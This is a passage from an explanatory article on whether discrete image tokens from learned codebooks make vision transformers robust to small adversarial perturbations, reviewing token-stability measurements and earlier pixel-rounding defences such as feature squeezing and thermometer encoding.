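# Discrete image tokens as a defence against small perturbations in vision transformers

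## What are discrete image tokens, and what counts as a small perturbation?

A discrete image token is a whole number that stands for a piece of an image. A neural network turns the piece into a vector, finds the closest vector in a fixed list it learned beforehand, called the codebook, and passes on only that entry's number. A codebook of 1,024 entries allows 1,024 different tokens. Engineers first built these tokens for generating images. Multimodal models, which handle images and text together, now also use them as image input, as Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues describe in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026).

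Discrete tokens attracted interest as a defence because small changes to an image can mislead classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which made GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, classify it differently. The vision transformer, a later design, also reads pixels as continuous vectors, so even the smallest change reaches the network. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, proposed giving it discrete tokens alongside the continuous vectors, arguing that the tokens are "invariant under small perturbations". Whether they are depends on how the tokens are produced and on what "small" means.

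### The continuous input of a vision transformer

A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of vectors. Its inventors built it for text, where each vector stands for a word or part of a word. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. With three colour channels, each patch holds 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix $E$ to get the patch's pixel token, a vector whose length is also 768 in ViT-Base.

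Two additions follow. The model puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, and it adds a learned position embedding to every vector, because the attention layers would otherwise have no record of where in the image a patch lay. The full input for $N$ patches is

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^NE] + E_{\text{pos}}.$$

This sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 of them in ViT-Base, which alternate self-attention with a small network that treats each token separately. In self-attention, the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token's new content is the weighted average of all the values:

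$$\text{Attn}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Any patch can therefore influence any other within a single layer. At the end, a classifier reads the label off the class token.

The first step, multiplication by $E$, is linear, so adding a change $\delta$ to a patch moves the pixel token by exactly $\delta E$. Halving the change halves the movement, and no change is too small to affect the token.

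Small changes can also add up, which is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. A single coordinate of a pixel token is a weighted sum of 768 pixel values. If an attacker can shift each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging choice is to shift every value in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For 768 inputs and an $\varepsilon$ of 4/255, this is about $12m$. Shifts of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. If all the weights have size $m$, the sum typically moves by about $0.43m$, which is 28 times less. One perturbation cannot line up with every weight vector in a deep network at once, so $12m$ is an upper limit for one coordinate, not an estimate for the whole model. But the difference explains why a network can tolerate random noise and still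 fail under attack.

### From a vector to an index

Vector quantisation puts a rounding step into this chain. An encoder network first maps the image $x$ to a grid of vectors, one for each region. Write $z_e(x)$ for one of them. The quantiser compares it with all $K$ codebook entries $e_1, \dots, e_K$ and picks the nearest:

$$k = \arg\min_{j}\,\lVert z_e(x) - e_j\rVert_2.$$

The index $k$ is the discrete token. The model then looks up entry $k$ in the codebook and passes the vector $e_k$ to the next component, because the index alone is of little use to a network. The encoder and the codebook make up the tokeniser.

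The quantiser replaces every vector that lies nearer to $e_k$ than to any other entry with $e_k$, and the region of all such vectors is a quantisation cell. Suppose that a two-dimensional codebook has the entries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). An encoder output of (0.3, 0.2) maps to the first entry. Moving it to (0.4, 0.1) leaves the index unchanged, so the rest of the model receives an identical input. But an output of (0.49, 0.2) has to move only 0.02 to cross into the second cell, which changes the vector passed on by a full unit. Quantisation therefore removes some small changes and magnifies others. Bhagwatkar and colleagues observe the same in image tokenisers, where embeddings that are close enough share an index but a slight shift at a cell's edge can change it.

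Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, usually worked with a codebook of 1,024 entries and a 16 by 16 grid of indices. When each index covers 16 by 16 pixels, 10 bits replace 6,144 bits of colour values. However, an index can also depend on pixels outside its region. The encoder includes an attention layer that draws on the whole image, so a change in one corner can in principle change the index of a region in another.

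### Learning the codebook

Nobody writes the codebook by hand. The standard recipe is the vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu's *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). It adds a second network, the decoder, which tries to rebuild the image from the codebook vectors alone. No labels enter into it. If $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt image and squared error measures the quality of the copy, the loss for one position is

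$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z_e(x) - \text{sg}[e_k]\rVert^2.$$

The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the training procedure to treat whatever is inside the brackets as a constant.

The first term, the reconstruction loss, trains the encoder and decoder. The second, the codebook loss, only moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output. Some implementations replace it with a running average, and *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this places each entry at the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it. The last term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the entry. Without it, the outputs could grow without limit while the codebook lagged behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that results hardly varied for values between 0.1 and 2.0. Esser and colleagues use the same three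 terms but leave out $\beta$.

With 512 entries and a 32 by 32 grid, this method stored images of 128 by 128 pixels in about one forty-third of the bits, and the copies looked slightly blurred. Esser and colleagues wanted stronger compression without the blur. Their variant, VQGAN, judges the copy by a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images instead of comparing pixels. It also trains a discriminator $D$, a network that tries to tell real patches from rebuilt ones by maximising

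$$\log D(x) + \log(1 - D(\hat{x})),$$

while the encoder, decoder and codebook work to minimise the same quantity. Papers call this contest "adversarial training" too, but it has nothing to do with resistance to attack.

Neither loss has a term that compares the tokens of an image with those of a slightly altered copy, so any stability under small changes is a by-product of compression. The commitment loss comes closest to encouraging this stability, because it pulls encoder outputs towards the codebook entries and so, often, away from the edges of their cells. But it does this only for the unaltered training images.

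The nominal size of a codebook is also a poor guide to how finely it divides the space. *VQ-Transplant* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that VQGAN used 3.4% of the entries in a 16,384-entry codebook and 0.5% in a 100,000-entry one, which is roughly 560 and 500 entries. Leaving most entries unused is a failure known as codebook collapse. The later methods in the same comparison used a far larger share of the codebook.

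### Training through a step with no gradient

Neural networks learn by back-propagation, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Within a cell, a small change in $z_e(x)$ doesn't change the lookup's output $e_k$, so the derivative is zero. At the edge of a cell, the output jumps, so there is no derivative. An encoder trained on the true gradient of the reconstruction loss would therefore never improve its reconstructions.

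The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The model quantises as normal on the forward pass, then copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output on the backward pass, as though the quantiser had returned its input unchanged. This takes one line of code, $z_q = z_e + \text{sg}[e_k - z_e]$, whose value is $e_k$ and whose derivative with respect to $z_e$ is one. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and calls the estimator "clearly" biased. It works tolerably when $z_e$ and $e_k$ are close together, and according to *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023), the purpose of the commitment loss is to keep them close.

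An attacker can use the same trick, since they also need a gradient to know which way to change the pixels. Bhagwatkar and colleagues use it this way.

### Noise, attacks and shifted data

Papers on robustness use the word for resistance to at least three different things, and success at one may say little about another.

Random noise is drawn by chance rather than chosen, for example independently for each pixel. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), deep networks are fairly robust to small amounts of it but fail as the noise increases, even where a person would still recognise the object.

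An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual rule, under which the attacker knows the whole model and can add any $\delta$ to an image $x$ as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$, so no pixel value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The attack succeeds if the classifier's top answer for $x+\delta$ is wrong. The benchmark sets $\varepsilon$, called the perturbation radius, to 4/255 for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

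An ordinary image file stores each colour channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a perturbation radius of 4/255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124, and a value of 2 anything from 0 to 6. Few people would notice a shift of this size, which is 1.6% of the full range. A pixel with values in the middle of the range can take nine values per channel, or 729 colours. The radius applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values in an image of 224 by 224 pixels may change at once.

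Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on, such as photographs in training and sketches in testing. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if researchers made them by altering existing images, for instance by adding blur or fog. Neither kind involves an attacker or a radius. Croce and colleagues point out that synthetic corruptions are often plainly visible, and that the score is an average over corruption types and severities, whereas an attack searches for the worst case.

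Resistance to one kind of perturbation carries over only partly to others. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that greater resistance to the worst perturbation of a given length provably brings greater resistance to random noise. Resistance to random noise, however, gives little protection against the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on images with random noise, then attacked it at a radius of 0.25. It misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images, depending on the noise, compared with 89.4% for a model with no defence. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* reports that resistance to synthetic distribution shifts need not extend to natural ones.

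The argument for discrete tokens concerns small perturbations, but the seven robustness test sets that Mao and colleagues report all measure distribution shift. A sketch of a dog differs from a photograph of the same dog by far more than 4/255 at most pixels, so a better score on sketches cannot come from tokens absorbing changes of 4/255 or less.

### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that calculating robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. If a model labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 300 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 50%, because a better attack might succeed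 on more images. Published robust accuracies of this sort are therefore upper bounds, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each, moves the image back inside the permitted radius:

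$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for that move back. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes one with no need of gradients. The leaderboard turns away models whose gradients are zero, and names those that rely on quantised inputs as an example, because such models can defeat the standard attacks without being any harder to fool.

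The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner problem, which is the attack, is to find the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters to reduce that loss. An early version of this training by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used the one-step attack, cut their model's error under attack on the handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

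Adversarial training takes more computing time, because every training step includes an attack, and it usually lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench with ordinary models. The adversarially trained models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, and their clean accuracy is 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same architecture. The most robust one reaches 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. The newest entry dates from 2024, so adversarial training can now do at least this well, and a rival defence has to at least approach these figures.

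### The hypothesis

An 8-bit image file already rounds pixel values, discarding any difference smaller than 1/255. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not react to changes below the precision of its input. A codebook seems to offer a way to make that precision coarser. Small changes to the pixels should move the encoder's output only a little, so the output should stay in its cell and the transformer should receive the same tokens as it would from the original image.

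A falsifiable version of the hypothesis is that, for most images, no perturbation within the radius changes any of the indices the tokeniser returns. A weaker version allows some indices to change, as long as enough stay the same to preserve the classifier's prediction.

Either version depends on the encoder, because the rounding happens after it. Rounding pixels directly gives cells whose width is known in pixel values. The cells of a learned codebook lie in the encoder's embedding space, and the encoder is a deep network, in which many tiny changes can add up to a large one before any rounding. We therefore cannot judge the protection from a cell's width without knowing how far a change of 4/255 in the pixels can move the embedding.

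## Do discrete tokens stay the same when an image changes slightly?

Many tokens change even when an image changes only slightly. In *Tokenize Image as a Set*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025) added random noise at 1% of an image's amplitude, and VQGAN returned a different token at almost a third of its positions. As hypothesised, rounding absorbs small movements in the encoder's output, but only while the output stays inside its quantisation cell. Whether it stays inside depends on how far it is from the cell's edge and how far it moves when the pixels change.

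### The distance to the edge of a cell

Write $h$ for an embedding, the encoder's output before rounding. Let $e_1$ be its nearest codebook entry and $e_2$ any other entry. The boundary between the two consists of the points that are equally far from both. If $h$ moves by a vector $v$, expanding the squares gives

$$\lVert h+v-e_2\rVert^2-\lVert h+v-e_1\rVert^2=\lVert h-e_2\rVert^2-\lVert h-e_1\rVert^2-2\,v\cdot(e_2-e_1).$$

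The terms in $\lVert v\rVert^2$ cancel, so the boundary is flat: a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more. The embedding reaches it when the right-hand side falls to zero. The shortest $v$ that achieves this points in the direction from $e_1$ to $e_2$, and its length is

$$d_{12}=\frac{\lVert h-e_2\rVert^2-\lVert h-e_1\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert}.$$

Voráček and Hein (2022) use the same formula in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* for classifiers that give an image the label of the closest stored example, or prototype. Their problem is harder than ours because several prototypes can share a label, and a move between two of those doesn't change the label. Every entry in a codebook is a different token, so the distance from $h$ to the edge of its cell is the formula's smallest value over all the other entries.

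With codebook entries $e_1=(0,0)$ and $e_2=(2,0)$, the quantiser maps the embedding $h=(0.9,0)$ to $e_1$, the nearer entry. The squared distances from $h$ to the entries are 0.81 and 1.21, and the entries are 2 apart, so $h$ is $(1.21-0.81)/(2\times 2)=0.1$ from the boundary between them. If $h$ moves 0.09 to the right, the output stays at $(0,0)$. If $h$ moves 0.12 to the right, the output jumps to $(2,0)$, about 17 times as far as the embedding moved.

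Only movement parallel to the line between the two entries changes an embedding's distance from the boundary. An embedding at $(0.9, 0.8)$ is also 0.1 from this boundary, and it could move any distance up or down without crossing it. An embedding that sits exactly on its entry can move up to half the distance to the nearest neighbouring entry in any direction without changing its token. Adding entries to the same region of space therefore captures more detail but makes tokens less stable, because the gaps between entries shrink.

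### What the encoder does to a change in the pixels

Noise and attacks change pixels, and the encoder can shrink or amplify that change before the embedding is assigned to a cell. If the encoder stretches distances near a given image by a factor of at most $L$ (that is, if it is locally $L$-Lipschitz), an image change of Euclidean length $r$ moves the embedding by at most $Lr$. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the corresponding result for a nearest-prototype classifier on top of a deep network: if its answer stays the same for every embedding within a distance $m$, it stays the same for every image within $m/L$. For a token, $m$ is the distance from the embedding to the edge of its cell. They also point out that ordinary training puts no limit on $L$, so a tiny change in the image can cause a very large change in the embedding.

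A perturbation of 4/255 is small at each pixel but not small as a whole. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Shifting each one by 4/255 gives a change of Euclidean length

$$\frac{4}{255}\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx 0.0157\times 443\approx 7.$$

The encoder would have to shrink every change of this length about 70-fold to guarantee that the token in the example above, with its margin of 0.1, stays the same. If the token depended only on its own 16 by 16 region, the relevant length would be 0.43, and shrinking it about fourfold would be enough. The example's codebook is invented, so neither reduction describes a real tokeniser.

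For a real tokeniser we would need to know $L$, but according to Khan and colleagues, computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so no known method is fast in general. A small $L$ also isn't enough, since an encoder that returns the same vector for every image has $L=0$ and is useless.

Their experiments suggest that the encoder matters more than the nearest-neighbour step. The same kinds of classifier were tested on an ordinary encoder and on one trained to keep its outputs close together when Gaussian noise is added to the input. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the nearest-prototype classifier with the constrained encoder was still about 52.9% accurate under projected gradient descent attacks with a radius of 0.20. Accuracy essentially collapsed for every model with an ordinary encoder, including the one that used prototypes. Training enforced the constraint only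 on sampled noise, so the measured accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

The direction of the change matters as much as its length. As with a single pixel token, random shifts mostly cancel, while shifts chosen to line up add together. Over 196,608 values, a small change aimed straight at the boundary moves the embedding towards it about $\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx 443$ times as far as random noise of the same length typically does. A fixed limit on the change at each pixel usually removes some of the attacker's advantage, but tokens that stay the same under random noise may still change under a chosen perturbation.

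### How many tokens survive random noise

Keeping every token the same is difficult, even when each one rarely changes. If each of 196 tokens had an independent 1% chance of changing, all of them would stay the same only $0.99^{196}\approx 14\%$ of the time. For a 50% chance that all stay the same, each token's chance of changing would have to be about 0.35%. Real tokens are not independent, because the encoder computes them from overlapping pixels. If their changes tend to occur together, more images will keep all their tokens than this calculation suggests.

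Geng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images, tokenised them again and measured the share of tokens that matched the originals. They give the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher number means less noise. The noise has 1% of the signal's amplitude at 40 dB, about 3% at 30 dB, 10% at 20 dB and about 32% at 10 dB. At 1 dB it is almost as strong as the image.

The comparison includes VQGAN, TiTok and the team's own TokenSet. TiTok uses a transformer to summarise the whole image in a short list of tokens instead of a grid.

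| Noise level | VQGAN, 256 tokens | TiTok, 128 tokens | TiTok, 256 tokens | TokenSet, 128 tokens | TokenSet, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dB | 69.2% | 83.4% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| 30 dB | 36.6% | 55.4% | 44.5% | 68.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 dB | 10.9% | 21.4% | 13.2% | 38.9% | 33.2% |
| 10 dB | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1.8% | 13.9% | 10.6% |
| 1 dB | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 7.9% | 5.7% |

Even at the lowest noise level, about 79 of VQGAN's 256 tokens change on average. At 30 dB, at most 36.6% of images could have kept all their VQGAN tokens, because a larger share would push the average overlap above the measured value. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the overlap for both TiTok and TokenSet, which fits the trade-off between detail and stability.

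Comparing decibels with a perturbation radius requires an assumption about the images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and have a root-mean-square of 0.5. Noise at 40 dB then has a standard deviation of about 1.3/255, and all but about one in 600 noise values stay within 4/255. At 30 dB the standard deviation is about 4/255, so the noise has roughly the same Euclidean length, 7, as a perturbation that changes every pixel value by the full radius of 4/255.

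In an earlier experiment, reported in *Stabilize the Latent Space for Image Autoregressive Modeling*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) found smaller losses. VQGAN changed 18.7% of its tokens at a ratio of 30 and 48.7% at 20, whereas Geng and colleagues' figures imply 63.4% and 89.1%. But Zhu and colleagues' VQGAN kept 68.3%, 33.7% and 9.9% of its tokens at ratios of 25, 15 and 5, close to what Geng and colleagues report at 40, 30 and 20. This steady gap of 15 dB would arise if one team's noise were about 5.6 times stronger at the same nominal level, perhaps because the teams scaled pixel values differently. They may also have used different versions of VQGAN. The exact noise level at which tokens begin to fail is therefore uncertain, but both teams find large losses under noise that leaves the picture easy to recognise.

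Zhu and colleagues also tried DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, as the encoder. They clustered its patch features and used the cluster centres as a codebook. VQGAN's encoder is trained to help rebuild pixels, which rewards recording fine texture, whereas DINOv2 learns features that distinguish images from one another. The DINOv2 tokens changed less often than VQGAN's at every noise level: 11.4% against 18.7% at a ratio of 30, 26.0% against 48.7% at 20, and 45.7% against 80.5% at 10. Both tokenisers assign each vector to the nearest entry, so the encoder probably explains much of the difference, although the codebooks differ too.

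### Tokens without positions

TokenSet, the most stable tokeniser in the table, builds on TiTok but treats its tokens as an unordered set. More precisely it is a multiset, since the same token can appear more than once:

$$\mathcal{T}=\{t_1,t_2,\dots,t_M\}.$$

A transformer encoder processes the image patches together with $M$ learned vectors, and the codebook turns the encoder's $M$ outputs into tokens. During training, Geng and colleagues shuffle the tokens before passing them to the decoder, which must rebuild the same image regardless of token order. The decoder learns to ignore the order, and the quality of the rebuilt images was identical in all five orderings the team tried, including a reversed and a sorted one.

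Geng and colleagues attribute the stability to this lack of fixed positions. A VQGAN token mostly reflects one small region of the image, so noise there can change it. Many of TokenSet's tokens respond to the whole image, so they should not depend too heavily on local detail. Certain tokens also seem to correspond to image content. Images with six copies of token 65 consistently show birds, and images with twelve copies of token 162 show dogs.

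A set match ignores position, which could inflate the overlap, so the team also scored TokenSet as an ordinary sequence. With 128 tokens at 30 dB, the overlap fell only from 68.4% to 68.1%. The largest drop at any setting was about two percentage points, so the looser scoring does not explain the result.

A view of the whole image cannot be the full explanation either, because TiTok's encoder has one too, yet the share of its tokens that stay the same at 30 dB is 13 percentage points lower. The shuffling is an obvious candidate for the rest, although the comparison doesn't rule out other differences between the models. Even TokenSet still changes most of its tokens at 20 dB, and its stability may come with less realistic rebuilt images. They score 2.74 on FID, which measures how far their statistics differ from those of real images (lower is better), while those from a TiTok model with half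 as many tokens score 1.70.

### Re-encoding and everyday edits

Research on watermarks also measures whether tokens stay the same. A developer can mark an AI-generated image by making the generator favour certain tokens in a secret pattern. A detector later converts the image back into tokens and checks for the pattern, which works only if enough of these tokens match the originals.

Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, generated 1,000 images with a VQGAN-based model and then converted the images back into tokens. Only 66% of the tokens matched the ones that had produced the images, although nobody had edited the images. In the same test on text from a Llama language model, 99.5% of tokens matched.

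Edits lowered the match further, to 31% after strong JPEG compression, 26% after blurring, 17% after noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 11% after doubling the brightness. The match was only 2% after rotating the image by 10 degrees and 1% after flipping or cropping it. These last three edits look harmless to a person, but they move the content to different positions in the grid, and the match compares tokens position by position. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how tokens respond to small changes in pixel values.

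The 66% figure comes from starting tokens produced by a generator, not taken from a photograph, and decoding such tokens can produce an image unlike any the encoder saw in training. Jovanović and colleagues give this as one cause of the mismatch. Tokenisers learn to turn an image into tokens and back into a similar image, but nothing trains them to recover the same tokens from a decoded image. When the team fine-tuned the decoder and a copy of the encoder to do this, the match on unedited images generally rose above 80%. The instability therefore results partly from what developers train tokenisers to do, and is not a fixed property of codebooks.

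In *Autoregressive Images Watermarking through Lexical Biasing*, Hui, Song and colleagues (2025) tokenised 5,000 ImageNet photographs, rebuilt the images from the tokens and tokenised the copies. A substantial share of the tokens stayed the same with all three tokenisers they tried. They then repeated the test with progressively smaller parts of each codebook. Consistency fell most for the tokeniser with the smallest full codebook, which had 1,024 entries. Removing entries widens the cells, which should help tokens stay the same, but it also makes the copy less accurate, so the tokens have to withstand a larger change.

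### Are the tokens "invariant under small perturbations"?

The phrase that Mao and colleagues use is correct for an embedding well inside its cell if the perturbation is small enough, but it is too strong as a general description of their tokens. Each token has its own threshold for changing, which depends on the margin and the encoder's sensitivity at that position. Their main implementation uses VQGAN, which has the lowest overlap of the tokenisers that Geng and colleagues compared. Faint random noise is enough to change many VQGAN tokens.

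This rules out the strict form of the hypothesis for VQGAN, which is that, for most images, no permitted perturbation changes any token. The assumption about pixel scale matters little here, because even in Zhu and colleagues' milder figures almost a fifth of the tokens change at 30 dB, and an attacker can choose a far more damaging direction than random noise. The weaker form, in which enough information survives to preserve the classifier's answer, is still possible.

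### When a changed token does little harm

A changed token need not change the prediction, because neighbouring entries may mean similar things. The geometry gives some support for this. At the point where an embedding crosses a boundary, it is equally far from both entries. If that distance is $r$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert\le 2r.$$

The jump is therefore at most twice the rounding error at the crossing. In the earlier example, the crossing is at $(1,0)$, one unit from each entry, and the jump is 2, the maximum. Where embeddings on both sides of a boundary stay close to the entries, crossing it replaces one vector with a similar one.

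In *Improving Autoregressive Image Generation through Coarse-to-Fine Token Prediction*, Guo, Zhang and Shieh (2025) tested how much replacing tokens with similar ones changes a decoder's output. They sorted a codebook of 16,384 entries into 2,048 clusters of similar vectors, an average of eight per cluster. They then generated images and swapped every token for a random member of its cluster. The pictures kept their structure and content, with only small differences in detail, though an exact-match comparison would have counted most of the tokens as changed. Guo and colleagues also note that VAR, a leading image generator, predicts the exact token less than 7% of the time on ImageNet test images, even with two billion parameters. Hui and colleagues found similar redundancy in VAR's codebook. Photographs rebuilt with only 10% of its 4,096 entries looked almost as good.

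Tokens that change by accident also tend to be replaced by similar ones. In *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared the original and re-encoded tokens of generated images and found that mismatched pairs resembled each other more than random pairs did. They designed a watermark that treats tokens in the same cluster as equivalent. Noise of up to 4/255 per pixel reduced the share of marked images their detector recognised from 99% to 91%. For a standard watermark that depends on each exact token and the one before it, the share fell from 94% to 39%.

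But clustering does not explain all of that difference. Another watermark in the same test has no clusters but favours the same tokens at every position, and its detection rate fell only from 99% to 90%. A detector can evidently tolerate many changed tokens if it adds up evidence from the whole image and an error in one token doesn't affect how the next is scored. A classifier could benefit in the same way, since attention combines information from all the patches.

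Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem because it can stay well above zero even under heavy noise. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity between VQGAN's clean and noisy representations was 0.910 at a ratio of 20, when almost half the tokens had changed. It was still 0.571 when the noise was as strong as the image and 96% of the tokens had changed.

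A classifier can give a different answer after an attack even when a decoder still rebuilds a similar picture from the tokens. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this with FlexTok, a tokeniser that also represents images as a list of tokens. Images rebuilt from its tokens after an attack still showed clearly recognisable subjects, but similar attacks fooled a classifier that used the same tokeniser.

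## What happened to earlier defences that rounded pixel values?

Before trying learned codebooks as a defence, researchers tried rounding pixel values. Two such defences, feature squeezing (2017) and thermometer encoding (2018), did well against the attacks of the time. On colour photographs, they lost most or all of that protection once attackers took the rounding into account. Discrete tokens also rely on a rounding step, so the way these defences failed is relevant to how discrete tokens should be tested.

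### Fewer shades per pixel

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reduced the number of shades available to each pixel value, a method known as colour-depth reduction. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits, the rounded value is

$$T(x)=\frac{\text{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

Three bits give eight levels, one-seventh apart. A value of 0.66 becomes 5/7, or about 0.71, and so does everything from 0.65 to 0.78. But 0.64 becomes 4/7, or about 0.57.

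Xu and colleagues ran up to eleven attacks on 100 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, rounding to four bits raised average accuracy on the attacked images from 2.3% to 44.8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.1%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rounding every pixel to black or white raised accuracy under attack from 13.0% to 62.7% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They mainly proposed a detector that compares the classifier's predictions for the original and simplified images and rejects the input if the predictions differ too much.

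In these accuracy tests, the attacker knew the classifier but not that its input would be rounded. For this reason, Xu and colleagues warned that rounding alone was not a safe defence. An attacker who knows about black-and-white rounding can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks plain grey to a person, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Attacks sometimes succeeded even when the attacker didn't know about the rounding. On ImageNet, accuracy with four-bit rounding was only 4% under the basic iterative method, an attack closely related to projected gradient descent. The attack changed pixel values by about 1/255, although the rounding levels were 17/255 apart.

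A simple calculation suggests how so small a change can get through. Suppose that pixel values lie evenly between levels a distance $\Delta$ apart, and an attacker raises them all by a smaller amount $\varepsilon$. Only a share $\varepsilon/\Delta$ of the values cross a rounding boundary, but each of those jumps by $\Delta$. The average rise is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}\times\Delta=\varepsilon,$$

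the same as without rounding. Here, one value in 17 would jump by 17/255 and the rest would stay put. A weighted sum over many pixels, the quantity behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, can therefore move about as far as before. The calculation fails if few values lie near a boundary, which is the case for MNIST.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, then tested an attacker who knows about the rounding. After each step of a standard attack, they rounded a copy of the image and checked whether the classifier got it wrong. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack succeeded on every image they tried, both on CIFAR-10 at three bits and on MNIST at one bit.

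The attack did not limit the size of its perturbations, so their size is more informative than the 100% success rate. On CIFAR-10, their average Euclidean length rose from 0.214 without rounding to 0.945 with it. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, this is an increase from about 1/255 to 4/255 per value, which He and colleagues still considered imperceptible. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.38 to 3.86, enough to move about 60 black pixels more than halfway to white. Rounding made the attacker's task harder, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest, because an attack gives only an upper bound on the perturbation needed, as Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

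### Thermometer encoding

Colour-depth reduction still gives the network one number per pixel value. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, replaced that number with a row of bits. With $l$ levels, bit $k$ of the code for a value $x$ is

$$\tau(x)_k=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x>k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, the encoder compares a pixel value of 0.66 with 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. The value exceeds the first six, so its code is 1111110000. A value of 0.62 has the same code, but 0.71 becomes 1111111000. The code fills with 1s from the left as the pixel gets brighter, like the column rising in a thermometer.

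Thermometer coding was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. The network can give each bit of the code its own weight, so raising a pixel from 0.6 to 0.7 may have a quite different effect from raising it from 0.7 to 0.8.

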